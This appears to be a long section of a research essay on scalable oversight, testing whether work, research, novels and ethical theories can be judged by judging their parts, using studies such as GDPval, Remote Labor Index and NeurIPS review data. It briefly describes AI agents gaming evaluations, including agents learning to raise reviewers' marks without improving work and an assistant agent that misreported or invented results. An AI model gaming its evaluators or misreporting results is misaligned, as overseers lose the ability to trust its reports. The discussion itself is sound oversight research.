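In the coordination game, training with this method took about 36,000 calls to an outside judge, compared with 148,000 for the earlier method. It still needed those calls to establish which attempts had succeeded, and no judge can reliably supply that information for hard-to-supervise tasks. Developers might train a model to write rubrics using tasks with known outcomes and then apply it to tasks without them, but Lyu and colleagues tested only games in which a program could check the final result.

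## How much paid work can be judged in parts?

Most of the experiments described so far used tasks chosen because someone could check the results, so they are weak evidence for the hypothesis's broadest claim, that people can judge most economically valuable work by judging simpler parts of it. Evidence about ordinary jobs comes from how employers and customers already judge work, and from collections of paid tasks that researchers have given to AI systems. Research is a useful test case because reviewers have long assessed papers against criteria and measured how often they agree.

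### The argument from firms

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that in most jobs judging the work must be easier than doing it. A company needs to know whether an employee is helping, but it can't spend as many hours assessing the work as the employee spends doing it. If these quick assessments contained no information, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that skipped the assessments would save money and outcompete the rest. Leike does not claim that companies judge their staff perfectly.

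The argument shows that managers do better than chance, but recursive reward modelling needs more than that. A manager can base a promotion on years of work. Suppose a manager who compares one piece of work from each of two employees picks the better employee only 55% of the time. After 200 independent comparisons, the better employee will be ahead about nine times in ten, so the promotion would be fairly reliable even though each comparison was barely better than chance. Training can average out random errors in the same way, but not a bias that the judges share.

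Managers also learn from events, such as a fall in sales or a customer complaint. A company can wait for this information, whereas someone rewarding an agent for a finished result often has to decide straight away. And a manager may form an overall impression of an employee without ever judging parts of the job separately. So even if Leike is right about companies, his argument supports only the claim that judging work is easier than producing it.

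### When an employer can measure only part of a job

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model an employee who divides effort between several activities, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. A bonus for a measured activity increases the effort the employee puts into it. If the activities compete for the employee's time, the employee puts less effort into the others.

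Suppose a technician works 40 hours a week. An hour of repairs is worth £50 to the company. Each of the first ten hours of preventive maintenance is worth £100, because it avoids later breakdowns, and any further maintenance is worth nothing. The company can count repairs, but it can't tell whether the technician has done the maintenance.

| Pay | Hours of repairs | Hours of maintenance | Value to the company |
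|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage, and the technician does what the company wants | 30 | 10 | £2,500 |
| Large bonus for each repair | 40 | 0 | £2,000 |

With the bonus, the number of repairs rises by a third while the value of the week's work falls by a fifth.

Holmström and Milgrom show that a flat wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one activity. This is one explanation for why so many professionals earn a salary instead of being paid by results. The employer can also put the measurable activities in one job and the rest in another. Leike cites companies as evidence that work can be judged, but these companies often pay people as though they could judge only part of it.

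A flat wage works in the model because people will do some work without a bonus. An agent in training has no such inclination, and it learns nothing from a constant reward. The closest substitute for a flat wage is to optimise the reward less strongly, for instance by stopping training early.

The model is an objection to recursive reward modelling only if the helpers miss something that matters. A helper that inspected the machines would solve the problem in the technician's case. The problem remains in jobs where nobody knows how to inspect an important part of the work or anything it leaves behind.

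### Work whose quality stays hidden

Leike notes that when consumers find a product hard to judge and there is little regulation, low-quality versions often flood the market. His example is nutritional supplements, which frequently contain harmful contaminants or less of the active ingredient than advertised. Buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to check. But a laboratory can easily divide this evaluation into parts, using one test to measure the dose and another to look for contaminants.

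Economists call goods and services "credence goods" if buyers can't judge their quality even after buying them. If a garage replaces a car's gearbox and the car then runs well, the owner never learns whether a much cheaper repair would have been enough. A second mechanic who examined the old gearbox could probably tell. In cases like this, a helper could supply the knowledge the customer lacks.

Delay is harder to overcome, because no helper can observe a result that hasn't happened yet. It may take decades to find out whether a pension plan, a school curriculum or a store for nuclear waste was any good. People usually judge such work by its method, for example by asking whether a pension adviser allowed for inflation, spread the investments and charged a reasonable fee.

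These questions are separate and fairly easy to answer, but the answers only show whether the adviser followed accepted practice. If that practice is wrong, an agent trained on the answers will learn to repeat the mistake. This risk may be acceptable for routine pension advice, but it is more serious for work that people commission because they want something better than current practice.

### Two collections of paid tasks

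Two research teams have tested AI systems on large collections of paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, uses 1,320 tasks gathered from experienced professionals. The tasks cover 44 mainly digital occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, including government, retail and wholesale trade. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

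Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. The projects include animated videos, architectural plans, computer games, product designs and music. The researchers gave AI systems the original instructions and files, and people compared the results with the professionals' work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
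|---|---|---|
| Question for the judges | Which of these unlabelled results is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this as being at least as good as the professional's version? |
| Tasks judged | 220 | 240 |
| Time a professional took | 404 minutes on average | 28.9 hours on average; median 11.5 hours |
| Time a judge took | 109 minutes on average | 11.4 minutes on average |
| Agreement between judges | 71% | 94.4% |
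| Best score in the 2025 study | 47.6% of results at least as good as the professional's (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% of projects acceptable (Manus) |

Remote Labor Index scores have since risen considerably. In a later update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest score, 15.8%.

In both studies people judged each result as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed rubrics for each project but often found them inadequate. Design work, for example, could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards. This is direct evidence from paid work that a list of criteria can leave out something important, though the researchers don't report how often the rubrics and the overall judgements disagreed.

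The studies therefore don't test whether verdicts on the parts lead to the right verdict on the whole. They do support the claim that judging work takes less time than producing it, but the conditions were favourable. The judges could compare the AI system's version with a professional's finished one, which nobody training an agent on new work would have.

The time saved by judging work instead of producing it also varied widely. Judging a Remote Labor Index project took about a sixtieth of the median time to produce one, while judging a GDPval task took more than a quarter of the production time. The tasks differed, but the quality of the AI systems' work probably explains part of the gap. Many Remote Labor Index results had glaring errors, and judges could stop as soon as they found one that made the work unusable. Mazeika and colleagues expect judging to take longer as the systems improve.

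The 94.4% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because almost every result failed. Two judges who each rejected 97% of the results at random would agree 94.2% of the time. A second exercise is more informative. Judges compared the work of two AI systems and could call a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices, and picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

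In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to reassess work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's version. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. So experienced people often disagree about finished work in their own occupation, even when they have everything they need to judge it.

### What the collections leave out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. They ruled out work that requires physical labour, a team, contact with the client or an open-ended contract. They also ruled out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Somebody can therefore judge every project in the collection as soon as it is finished.

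The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories, but that doesn't mean people can judge 23/64 of freelance work. The researchers excluded some categories for reasons unrelated to how hard the work is to judge. For instance, they left out most legal work to protect personal information, and article writing because AI systems could already do many such jobs. People also spend much more money on some categories than on others.

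GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, specialised company software or communication between people. Its instructions also state precisely what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out more of the task itself. Professionals often have to work out what a task requires, and someone then has to judge whether they understood the problem as well as whether they solved it.

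Brand and Burnham (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report by the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect progress on these collections to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI systems could do whole digital jobs.

Both teams chose work partly because it was practical to judge. Their results give some idea of how well people judge such work, but not of how common it is. None of the studies described here measures the share of paid work that people can judge in parts, so no figure supports the word "most".

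### How far do reviewers of research agree?

Leike's main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that has twice had two committees review the same papers independently. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject, which he calls "an incredibly high agreement rate".

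The committees would have agreed on many papers by chance, because they reject most of what they receive. For example, each committee might accept only 100 of the same 400 papers.

| Decisions on 400 papers | At 77% agreement | If both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 54 | 25 |
| Only one accepts | 92 | 150 |
| Both reject | 254 | 225 |
| Agreement | 77% | 62.5% |

Of the 100 papers that one committee accepts, the other rejects 46. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching summary of the 2014 and 2021 experiments, reporting that the conference would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had repeated the process. Random choice would have rejected 75, so the reviews do contain information, but they achieve only about two fifths of the possible improvement over chance.

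Leike also says the committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk. This would be strong evidence that reviewers recognise outstanding work if it means that one committee nearly always accepted the papers the other rated highest. It would be much weaker evidence if the percentage covers all papers, because few papers get such a rating and the committees would agree on most of the others just by not giving it.

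Two committees can agree because they follow the same fashion or overlook the same error, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. Kirgis and colleagues note that conference reviewers are often not experts on the paper's subject, and that NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line. The experiments therefore support a limited version of Leike's argument, in which twelve hours of reviewing produces a weak but real signal about work that took a thousand hours.

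Reviewers also differ in what they criticise. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. The points raised by two human reviewers overlapped by only 3.4%, so a single reviewer's list of flaws is far from complete.

AI reviewers made criticisms that the human reviewers had not, and the scientists considered 81.8% of these correct. But the overlap between AI reviewers was 20.9%, far higher than between human reviewers, so using several AI reviewers adds less variety than using several people. A panel of three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms.

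### Engineering without good research

Kirgis and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could do research good enough for NeurIPS to accept. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the answers in more depth than most conference reviewers.

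The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But they made little progress on the research questions, and the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The paper that scored 1 was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It received 2 out of 4 each for clarity, significance and originality, and 1 out of 4 for quality. The agent had tried a few ways of using the model's internal signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap", and the passable marks on the other criteria could not make up for the unsupported conclusion.

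AI reviewers had assessed the drafts while the agents worked, and had raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. In the other paper, for example, both the AI reviewers and the human reviewer pointed out that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. The human reviewer considered this a central flaw, but the AI reviewers listed it alongside many minor complaints, and the agent gave them all similar weight. It added caveats and narrowed its claims, although it needed to redesign the experiments.

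The AI reviewers identified many of the right parts, but the agents did not combine the verdicts properly. Narrow factual checks went better. In five cases an assistant agent misreported or invented a result, and the lead agent caught the error every time.

The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI systems had written them. Both papers were poor, so the results don't show whether the AI reviewers could recognise good research or would have rejected any paper. The core research team disclosed that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI systems would soon improve themselves without limit. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but stronger models have appeared since.

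The human reviewers gave clear verdicts, which is some evidence that people can judge research. But Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in such depth takes days and requires experts on the exact question, so they could study only two papers.

### Is review becoming the bottleneck?

As AI systems make work cheaper to produce, the cost of checking it becomes a larger part of the total. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated this for GDPval. In one of their scenarios, a professional has a model attempt the task, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

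model's time + review time + (chance of failure × time to do the task).

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the professional's version 39% of the time. The expected time with the model is therefore 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for review, and 0.61 × 404 for redoing the work when the model fails. That comes to about 360 minutes, compared with 404 without the model. The model worked 90 times faster than the professional, but using it reduced the total time by only 11%. A model that succeeds less than about 27% of the time makes the work slower, because reviewing its output takes more time than its successes save.

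Even if the model always succeeded, fully reviewing every result would limit the professional to working about 3.7 times faster. Halving the review time would then almost double that speed, whereas with GPT-5's success rate it would only raise the saving from 11% to 24%. So the better models become, the more people gain from dividing an evaluation so that they can do it faster.

The calculation assumes that reviewers never approve a bad result, and it leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes. Among the GPT-5 results that lost to a professional's version, experts rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning that using them could cause real harm. The harm from one such mistake could outweigh the time saved on many other tasks.

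*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible scientific manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. Reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, which was reasonable when writing well took effort. Now that anyone can produce competent prose on demand, Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore it. The paper argues for this without measuring it, but the argument affects the 2018 paper's list of criteria for judging research. "Clear and well written" was the easiest criterion to check, and it may no longer help reviewers guess whether a paper meets the harder ones.

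The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version.

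The company reached its target after ten months. The developers do not seem to have done it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. But the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
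| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer went on commenting on about three pull requests a month but doubled the number approved without comment. People were doing about as much careful reviewing as before, so they do not seem to have neglected reviewing in order to write more code, the explanation that Holmström and Milgrom's model might suggest. But their careful reviewing covered a smaller share of the code, a change that the company's chosen measure, the count of merged pull requests, did not reflect.

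The company's solution resembles assisted evaluation in that AI systems now check most of the work, but nearly a third of its pull requests had no human reviewer. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the program is gradually becoming harder to maintain.

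## Can a novel be judged from reports on its parts?

Leike and colleagues give the example of evaluating a fantasy novel using reports on its plot, characters, prose and grammar, but they do not apply it to an actual novel. Applying it to a well-known one shows what people can judge from such reports, especially if the book's parts look weak on their own.

### Four reports on one book

Stevens, the butler of an English country house, narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's Booker Prize-winning novel *The Remains of the Day* (1989). In 1956 he drives to the West Country to see Miss Kenton, a former housekeeper. On the way he remembers his years serving Lord Darlington, who worked for friendship with Nazi Germany. Stevens admits only near the end that he loved Miss Kenton and that he gave his best years to a mistaken cause.

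| Report | What the user would learn | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | A butler visits a former colleague, finds that she won't be coming back, and prepares to go home | Whether so few events can sustain a novel |
| Characters | Stevens barely changes until the end, and readers know Miss Kenton only through him | Whether his blindness is a weakness of the book or its subject |
| Prose | Formal, slow and evasive | Whether the style suits the story |
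| Spelling and grammar | Almost no errors | Nothing, for this book |

The first three questions have the same answer. Ishiguro makes the prose evasive because Stevens is hiding something, and the small plot matters because of what he hides. On the night his father dies upstairs, Stevens goes on serving guests. He never tells the reader that he is upset. The reader finds out when Lord Darlington remarks that Stevens looks as though he is crying, and Stevens blames the strain of a hard day.

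Suppose the user treats the reports as verdicts and gives the novel two marks out of five for plot, two for characters, two for prose and five for grammar, a total of 11 out of 20. The more serious problem is that an agent trained on these marks could learn to raise them by making the novel worse. If Stevens described his feelings frankly, a helper might raise the marks for prose and characters, but the scene with Lord Darlington would lose its point.

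Even the grammar check can go wrong. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, the narrator's spelling improves after an operation raises his intelligence, then deteriorates as the effect fades. A helper who corrected the errors would remove part of the story.

### Three arguments against judging by parts

The philosopher G. E. Moore stated the problem in general form in *Principia Ethica* (1903). According to his principle of organic unities, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His main example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought the object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and mere awareness has little value either, but the two together are very good.

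Moore also thought that a part keeps its own value whatever whole it belongs to. He could therefore write the total as a sum with an extra term:

value on the whole = values of the parts + value of the whole as a whole.

The interaction between a novel's parts is less damaging to the decomposition hypothesis than it first appears. Correct verdicts on the parts stay correct, but the user also needs a verdict on how the parts work together. Nobody can calculate that verdict from the others, and a fixed weighted sum of them leaves it out, so someone has to consider the whole book.

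In "The Heresy of Paraphrase", the last chapter of *The Well Wrought Urn* (1947), the American literary critic Cleanth Brooks argued that a prose statement of what a poem says doesn't capture its real meaning. A critic who tries to make the statement accurate has to keep adding qualifications, and it grows longer without becoming equivalent to the poem. Brooks still allowed critics to use paraphrases as pointers, provided they don't mistake them for the poem. His argument also applies to summaries.

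He was writing about poems, and novels usually lose less in summary. A good summary can show whether a detective story's solution fits its clues. A summary of *The Remains of the Day* has to either repeat Stevens's evasions, which would mislead the user, or explain them, which would do the reader's work of seeing through them. In the second case the user learns what the book is about but gets little evidence of how well it works.

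In "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley argued that facts anyone can observe never guarantee an aesthetic quality such as grace or delicacy. A vase may be delicate because of its pale colours and slender curves, but another with pale colours and slender curves may be insipid. No list of such features is sufficient, however long, and noticing the quality takes taste. Sibley did accept that features can rule a quality out. For example, a painting that consists only of a few very pale bars can't be garish.

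If Sibley is right, someone with only a list of a novel's sentence lengths, word frequencies and plot events could sometimes establish that it lacks an aesthetic quality such as grace, but never that it has one. This counts against written rubrics more than against reward models. Sibley denied that anyone could state a rule sufficient for calling something graceful, but people learn to recognise grace from examples. A reward model also learns from examples, though it would take experiments to find out whether it learns the same quality that people see.

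### Critics also point to parts

Critics defend their verdicts by discussing particular scenes, sentences and characters. Sibley himself described how a critic points out a detail, compares it with something else or offers a metaphor, and the listener looks again and sees the quality the critic means. The listener needs the work in front of them, because the details only show them where to look. In recursive reward modelling, a helper could similarly direct the user to the six pages that matter most. The user would then read more than a summary but far less than the whole book.

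A helper can also use its reading of the whole novel to report on one part. A helper that had read all of *The Remains of the Day* could write that the prose is evasive because the narrator is, and that this makes the scene of his father's death more moving. Leike's method allows this, since only the question has to be narrow. This is a good reply to Moore and Brooks, because the report on prose, or a separate report on how the parts fit together, can describe how the parts interact.

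However, reporting on this novel's prose in the light of the whole book takes much of the judgement needed to assess the book, though it is still easier than writing it.

### When a crowd writes the story

Experiments on crowd-written fiction compare people who look at a whole story with people who work on it section by section. Kim, Sterman and colleagues (2016), in *Mechanical Novel*, had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk write and revise short stories of six scenes. In each round:

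1. Workers read the whole story and wrote what they liked, what they wished were different, and a "what if" suggestion for changing it.
2. Other workers voted for one suggestion, which became the goal.
3. Workers chose which scenes had to change to meet the goal, and how.
4. Others rewrote those scenes, and a vote decided which version to keep.

A comparison group also chose scenes and edited them, but without first agreeing on a goal for the story. Both groups started from the same five drafts and revised them five times. Other workers then read pairs of finished stories. They preferred the ones written with shared goals by 133 votes to 82, and judged the plots of those stories more complete by 145 to 67. They found no clear difference in coherence, and the comparison stories had fewer typing errors.

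The result is encouraging but not very secure. The votes cover only five pairs of stories, and the preferred stories were much longer (about 1,010 words on average, compared with 620), which may be partly why readers liked them.

A second test is closer to evaluation. An experienced writer made six versions of a finished story, each with a different fault, and the researchers recorded how often workers voted to change the faulty section. When the ending was bad, 61% of the votes in the group with shared goals identified it, compared with 30% in the comparison group. When the fault was typing errors, the figures were 9% and 50%. With only about 30 votes in each case, the exact figures are uncertain, but one would expect this pattern, because people who think about the whole story notice faults in its structure, while those who look at separate sections notice faults in the sentences.

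The crowd could not always repair the faults it found. Workers in the goal-setting group often noticed unnecessary characters in one story, but none of their four edits to it solved the problem. In one of the finished stories, they never settled whether the heroine's mother or grandmother had died.

Kim and colleagues first asked workers to write an outline, but later workers followed it too strictly. *Ensemble*, an earlier system, gave each story a leader who kept the overall vision while volunteers contributed ideas. Both designs give someone a view of the whole. In *Mechanical Novel*, every worker who criticised a story had to be able to read all of it, which is easy for a 1,000-word story but much more work at 100,000 words.

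### Fourteen tests for a short story

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty and colleagues split the task of judging a story into parts, rather than the task of writing one. With eight writing experts, they developed 14 yes-or-no tests modelled on the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a psychological test. The tests cover topics such as pacing, the ending, character development and originality of form.

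One test is whether the story works on more than one level of meaning. The expert who suggested it wanted pieces that readers could not have "simply paraphrased or summed up". Brooks's objection to judging by summaries thus became a checklist item. A judge can apply it only after reading the story, but it shows that a checklist can include questions about the whole.

Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from the *New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 with the same plots and similar lengths. Three experts judged each story. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, while the best model's stories passed 30%.

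| What the experts judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Single tests, on average | Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.41 |
| Whether the parts form a unified whole | Fleiss's kappa | 0.27 |
| Whether there are several levels of meaning | Fleiss's kappa | 0.66 |
| The number of tests passed | Pearson correlation | 0.69 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that experts agree more about the total than about the parts, and advise giving all 14 tests to one expert instead of dividing them among several. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) also takes the figures as support for using the tests as a set. If this is right, errors about the parts partly cancel out in the total, which favours recombination.

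Kappa and correlation are different measures, so 0.69 and 0.41 are not directly comparable. The stories also varied widely in quality. Experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first of the four in its group 89% of the time, and anyone who can tell a published story from a 2023 model's attempt will tend to give the published one a higher total. The correlation is therefore little evidence of whether experts would agree on which of two good stories is better.

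The experiment also doesn't show that the tests improved anyone's judgement, because no group judged the stories without them. Each expert read the whole story before answering and could revise earlier answers, so every verdict on a part came from someone who knew the whole. The results do rule out combining the verdicts by requiring a story to pass every test. Only 61% of the verdicts on character development in the *New Yorker* stories were passes, so under that rule these professionally published stories would have failed at least 39% of their assessments.

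### Can a model stand in for the reader?

When the three models applied the tests themselves, their agreement with the experts was close to zero on average. Those models are now very old, but more recent results are still mixed. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of human-written stories with people's. Agreement was weak even on the seven qualities where it was statistically significant, and for surprise there was almost none (a correlation of 0.01).

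Using several models as judges may not help. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), three models' judgements of creativity, originality and surprise agreed closely, but this may only reflect shared preferences.

Models trained on people's choices judge stories better than general-purpose models do. *LitBench* (2025) trained a reward model on readers' preferences between stories posted on Reddit, and it matched human preferences 78% of the time. On newly generated stories, people chose the story it scored higher 57% of the time and the other 41%, while the best general-purpose judge did no better than chance. The reward model scored complete stories without a list of criteria. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models on professional editors' changes to particular passages, after finding that leading models were close to chance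 at judging writing quality. Professionals' judgements agreed with these reward models, so edits to parts can also train a model to give a useful overall score, at least for short pieces.

Developers have not settled whether to reward the parts or the whole. *Writer-R1* (2026) adds up the marks for each item in a rubric and divides by the maximum. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, has a stronger model score each quality separately and quote evidence from the text. *UniCreative* (2026) compares two complete texts, on the grounds that a score such as 8 out of 10 means little on its own. A judge comparing whole texts can count the stiff prose of *The Remains of the Day* as a strength, but a judge scoring separate items can do so only by marking each one with the whole book in mind.

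### From passages to books

Most of this work uses short texts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 expert writers competed with three models to write 200–450 words in the style of a chosen author, and models trained on the author's complete works reached an expert level. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which also used excerpts of up to 450 words, argues that such excerpts test the voice a writer must sustain in a longer work, and that good excerpts are a building block for books. This assumes that good parts make a good whole. Many novels need a good voice, but a reader can't tell from 450 words whether the rest of the book justifies its ending or whether the style becomes tiresome by page 200.

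Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, provide the most direct evidence on whole novels. They collected 600 recent books averaging 121,000 tokens and compared models' scores for 150 of them with readers' average ratings on Goodreads. The models read the books in four ways. The table converts the published correlations into the share of book pairs that a model would rank in the same order as readers, ignoring ties. Guessing would give 50%.

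| How the model judged the book | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read it all at once (shorter books only) | 53% | 52% |
| Scored each chapter, with a summary of the earlier ones, and averaged the scores | 58% | 58% |
| Revised its verdict after each chapter | 55% | 56% |
| Judged from a summary of plot and characters plus excerpts | 57% | 57% |

Dividing the book helped a little, but learning what readers care about helped more. The best result, 64%, came from NovelCritique, a small model that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 reader reviews. Its input was only summaries and excerpts, so reports on parts contain some information about how much readers will like a book.

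All the general-purpose models in the study predate 2025 and had difficulty with long texts. Dividing the book may have helped by making up for that weakness, in which case the advantage could disappear with models that handle long texts better. The study also uses average Goodreads ratings as its standard, and these measure a book's popularity among people who chose to read it.

Yang and Jin found that scores for plot and characters predicted the ratings best, and scores for writing and world-building worst. They suggest that most published novels differ little in the quality of their writing and world-building. Weights based on this finding would suit the average novel but undervalue *The Remains of the Day*, whose merit lies mostly in its writing. Yang and Jin warn that the finding needs further testing.

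People also find books hard to judge in parts. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) had people assess AI-written books averaging 49,000 words. They answered five questions about each of five sampled passages and five about the whole book, including how surprising the ending was. Their agreement was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this to how subjective the task is and how long the books are. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) used the same 30 questions for books in six languages, with two volunteers per book. Neither study had a group that read the books in full and judged them without passages or questions, so the low agreement can't be attributed to the sampling.

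### What a helper that reads everything changes

Now that a model can read a whole novel at once, a helper can detect that a remark in chapter 2 changes the meaning of chapter 19, and it can easily do so for every draft. This largely removes the burden of reading, which the 2018 example was meant to reduce.

The user still has to decide whether to believe the report. Some claims are easy to check. If the helper reports that a character dies in chapter 4 and speaks in chapter 9, the user can look at both pages. Claims that an ending is earned or that a dull opening pays off are much harder to check. The user could look at the passages the helper cites, but the claims are about how those passages affect someone who has read everything in between.

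A person can check this kind of claim by reading the book, which gives novels an advantage over many other tasks. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 drafts and each takes ten hours to read. Reading them all would take 10,000 hours, but reading 20 chosen at random would take 200 and give a rough idea of how often the reports are misleading. The user should judge each draft before seeing the report on it, to avoid being influenced. These checks would have to continue throughout training, since the agent may learn to write books that get better reports than they deserve.

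### Is writing fuzzy but easy to supervise?

Writing is a fuzzy task, but it may still be easy to supervise if readers' errors are mostly random. There is a good case for this view, since readers' reactions are a large part of what makes a novel successful, and readers are unlikely to be wrong about whether they enjoyed a book. Misjudging a novel also does little harm.

Publishers already make expensive decisions on this basis. According to The Week's *When bots write books*, 14 publishers bid for the US rights to Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and one agreed to pay more than $2 million. The deal collapsed after his agents raised concerns about AI, though Falade says he used it only for research. The dispute was about who wrote the book, so the bids still suggest that professionals can agree that a novel is worth publishing.

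Averaging out readers' random errors takes a lot of time when they must read whole books. If each reader has a 60% chance of preferring the better of two novels, a majority of 25 independent readers will be right about 85% of the time. If each book takes ten hours to read, that one comparison takes 500 hours. Reports on parts could make such comparisons practical even if each report were less reliable than a full reading.

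Some errors are also systematic. When *LitBench* paired stories using only their upvotes and posting times, the resulting judge favoured longer stories. The researchers could correct for length because they knew to look for it. Readers may overlook a subtler habit until it has recurred many times in a book. After the horror novel *Shy Girl* came out in Britain, readers who suspected that AI had written it pointed out, among other signs, that "sharp" or "sharply" appears 159 times in 247 pages. Rowe, in *'Femgore' horror novel pulled from shelves*, reports that the novel had nearly 5,000 Goodreads ratings, averaging 3.5 stars, and that Hachette withdrew it over the allegations. The author, Mia Ballard, denies using AI and says an acquaintance who edited the book may have done so.

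A helper could find such repetition in seconds and trainers could penalise it, but they can't do the same for faults in taste that a whole generation of readers shares. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly when it appeared in 1851, and its reputation as a great novel dates largely from the 1920s. Asking more readers in the 1850s would have confirmed the first verdict. Writing a novel to please people who already know what they like is probably a fuzzy task that is still easy to supervise, and reports on the parts can save much of the reading. But when readers have to learn how to read a novel, their first judgements may be wrong in the same direction, and a helper trained on those judgements would report the book's strengths as faults.

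## Can a new ethical theory be judged by people who do not yet hold it?

Readers who judge a new ethical theory have to rely on moral beliefs that will be mistaken if the theory is right. They can still ask whether it is new, clear and consistent, and whether its arguments work. We can see how much these questions reveal by looking at an older theory.

### What Bentham's first readers could have checked

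In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham judged actions and laws by one standard, the principle of utility, under which an action is right if it tends to increase the happiness of those it affects. Suppose a reader that year had several helpers who each read the book and reported on one question.

| Question | What a helper could have reported |
|---|---|
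| Is it clear? | Mostly. Bentham lists seven properties of a pleasure, such as its intensity and duration, but gives no unit for comparing one person's pleasure with another's |
| Is it consistent? | His earlier slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", names two aims that can conflict |
| Is it new? | Partly. Francis Hutcheson had used almost the same slogan in 1725, but nobody had applied the idea so systematically to criminal law |
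| Is the argument good? | Bentham says that nobody can prove the principle directly, and claims that its critics rely on it without noticing. Kant had recently defended duties without doing so |
| Does it fit accepted moral judgements? | Often, but some of its implications would shock most readers |

These reports would have been useful. For instance, simple arithmetic is enough to find the conflict in the slogan. One law gives 60 people out of 100 one unit of happiness each, and another gives the other 40 three units each. The first law benefits more people, but the second produces twice as much happiness. Bentham later dropped the words about the greatest number, partly because they seemed to let a majority oppress a minority.

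The last question is the difficult one. In about 1785, Bentham wrote an essay applying his principle to sex between men, then a capital crime in England, and found no harm that could justify punishing it. He did not publish the essay, and it first appeared in print in 1978. A helper who worked out the same implication in 1789 would have reported, correctly, that the theory contradicted a judgement almost every reader shared. The reader would have counted that implication against the theory, whereas most British readers today would count it in the theory's favour.

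The same helper could have reported that the theory seems to permit punishing an innocent person if this would prevent a deadly riot. Many philosophers still consider that a serious objection. Both reports describe a conflict between the theory and a firm moral judgement, and a reader can't tell from either report which of the two is wrong.

### Principles and judgements that change together

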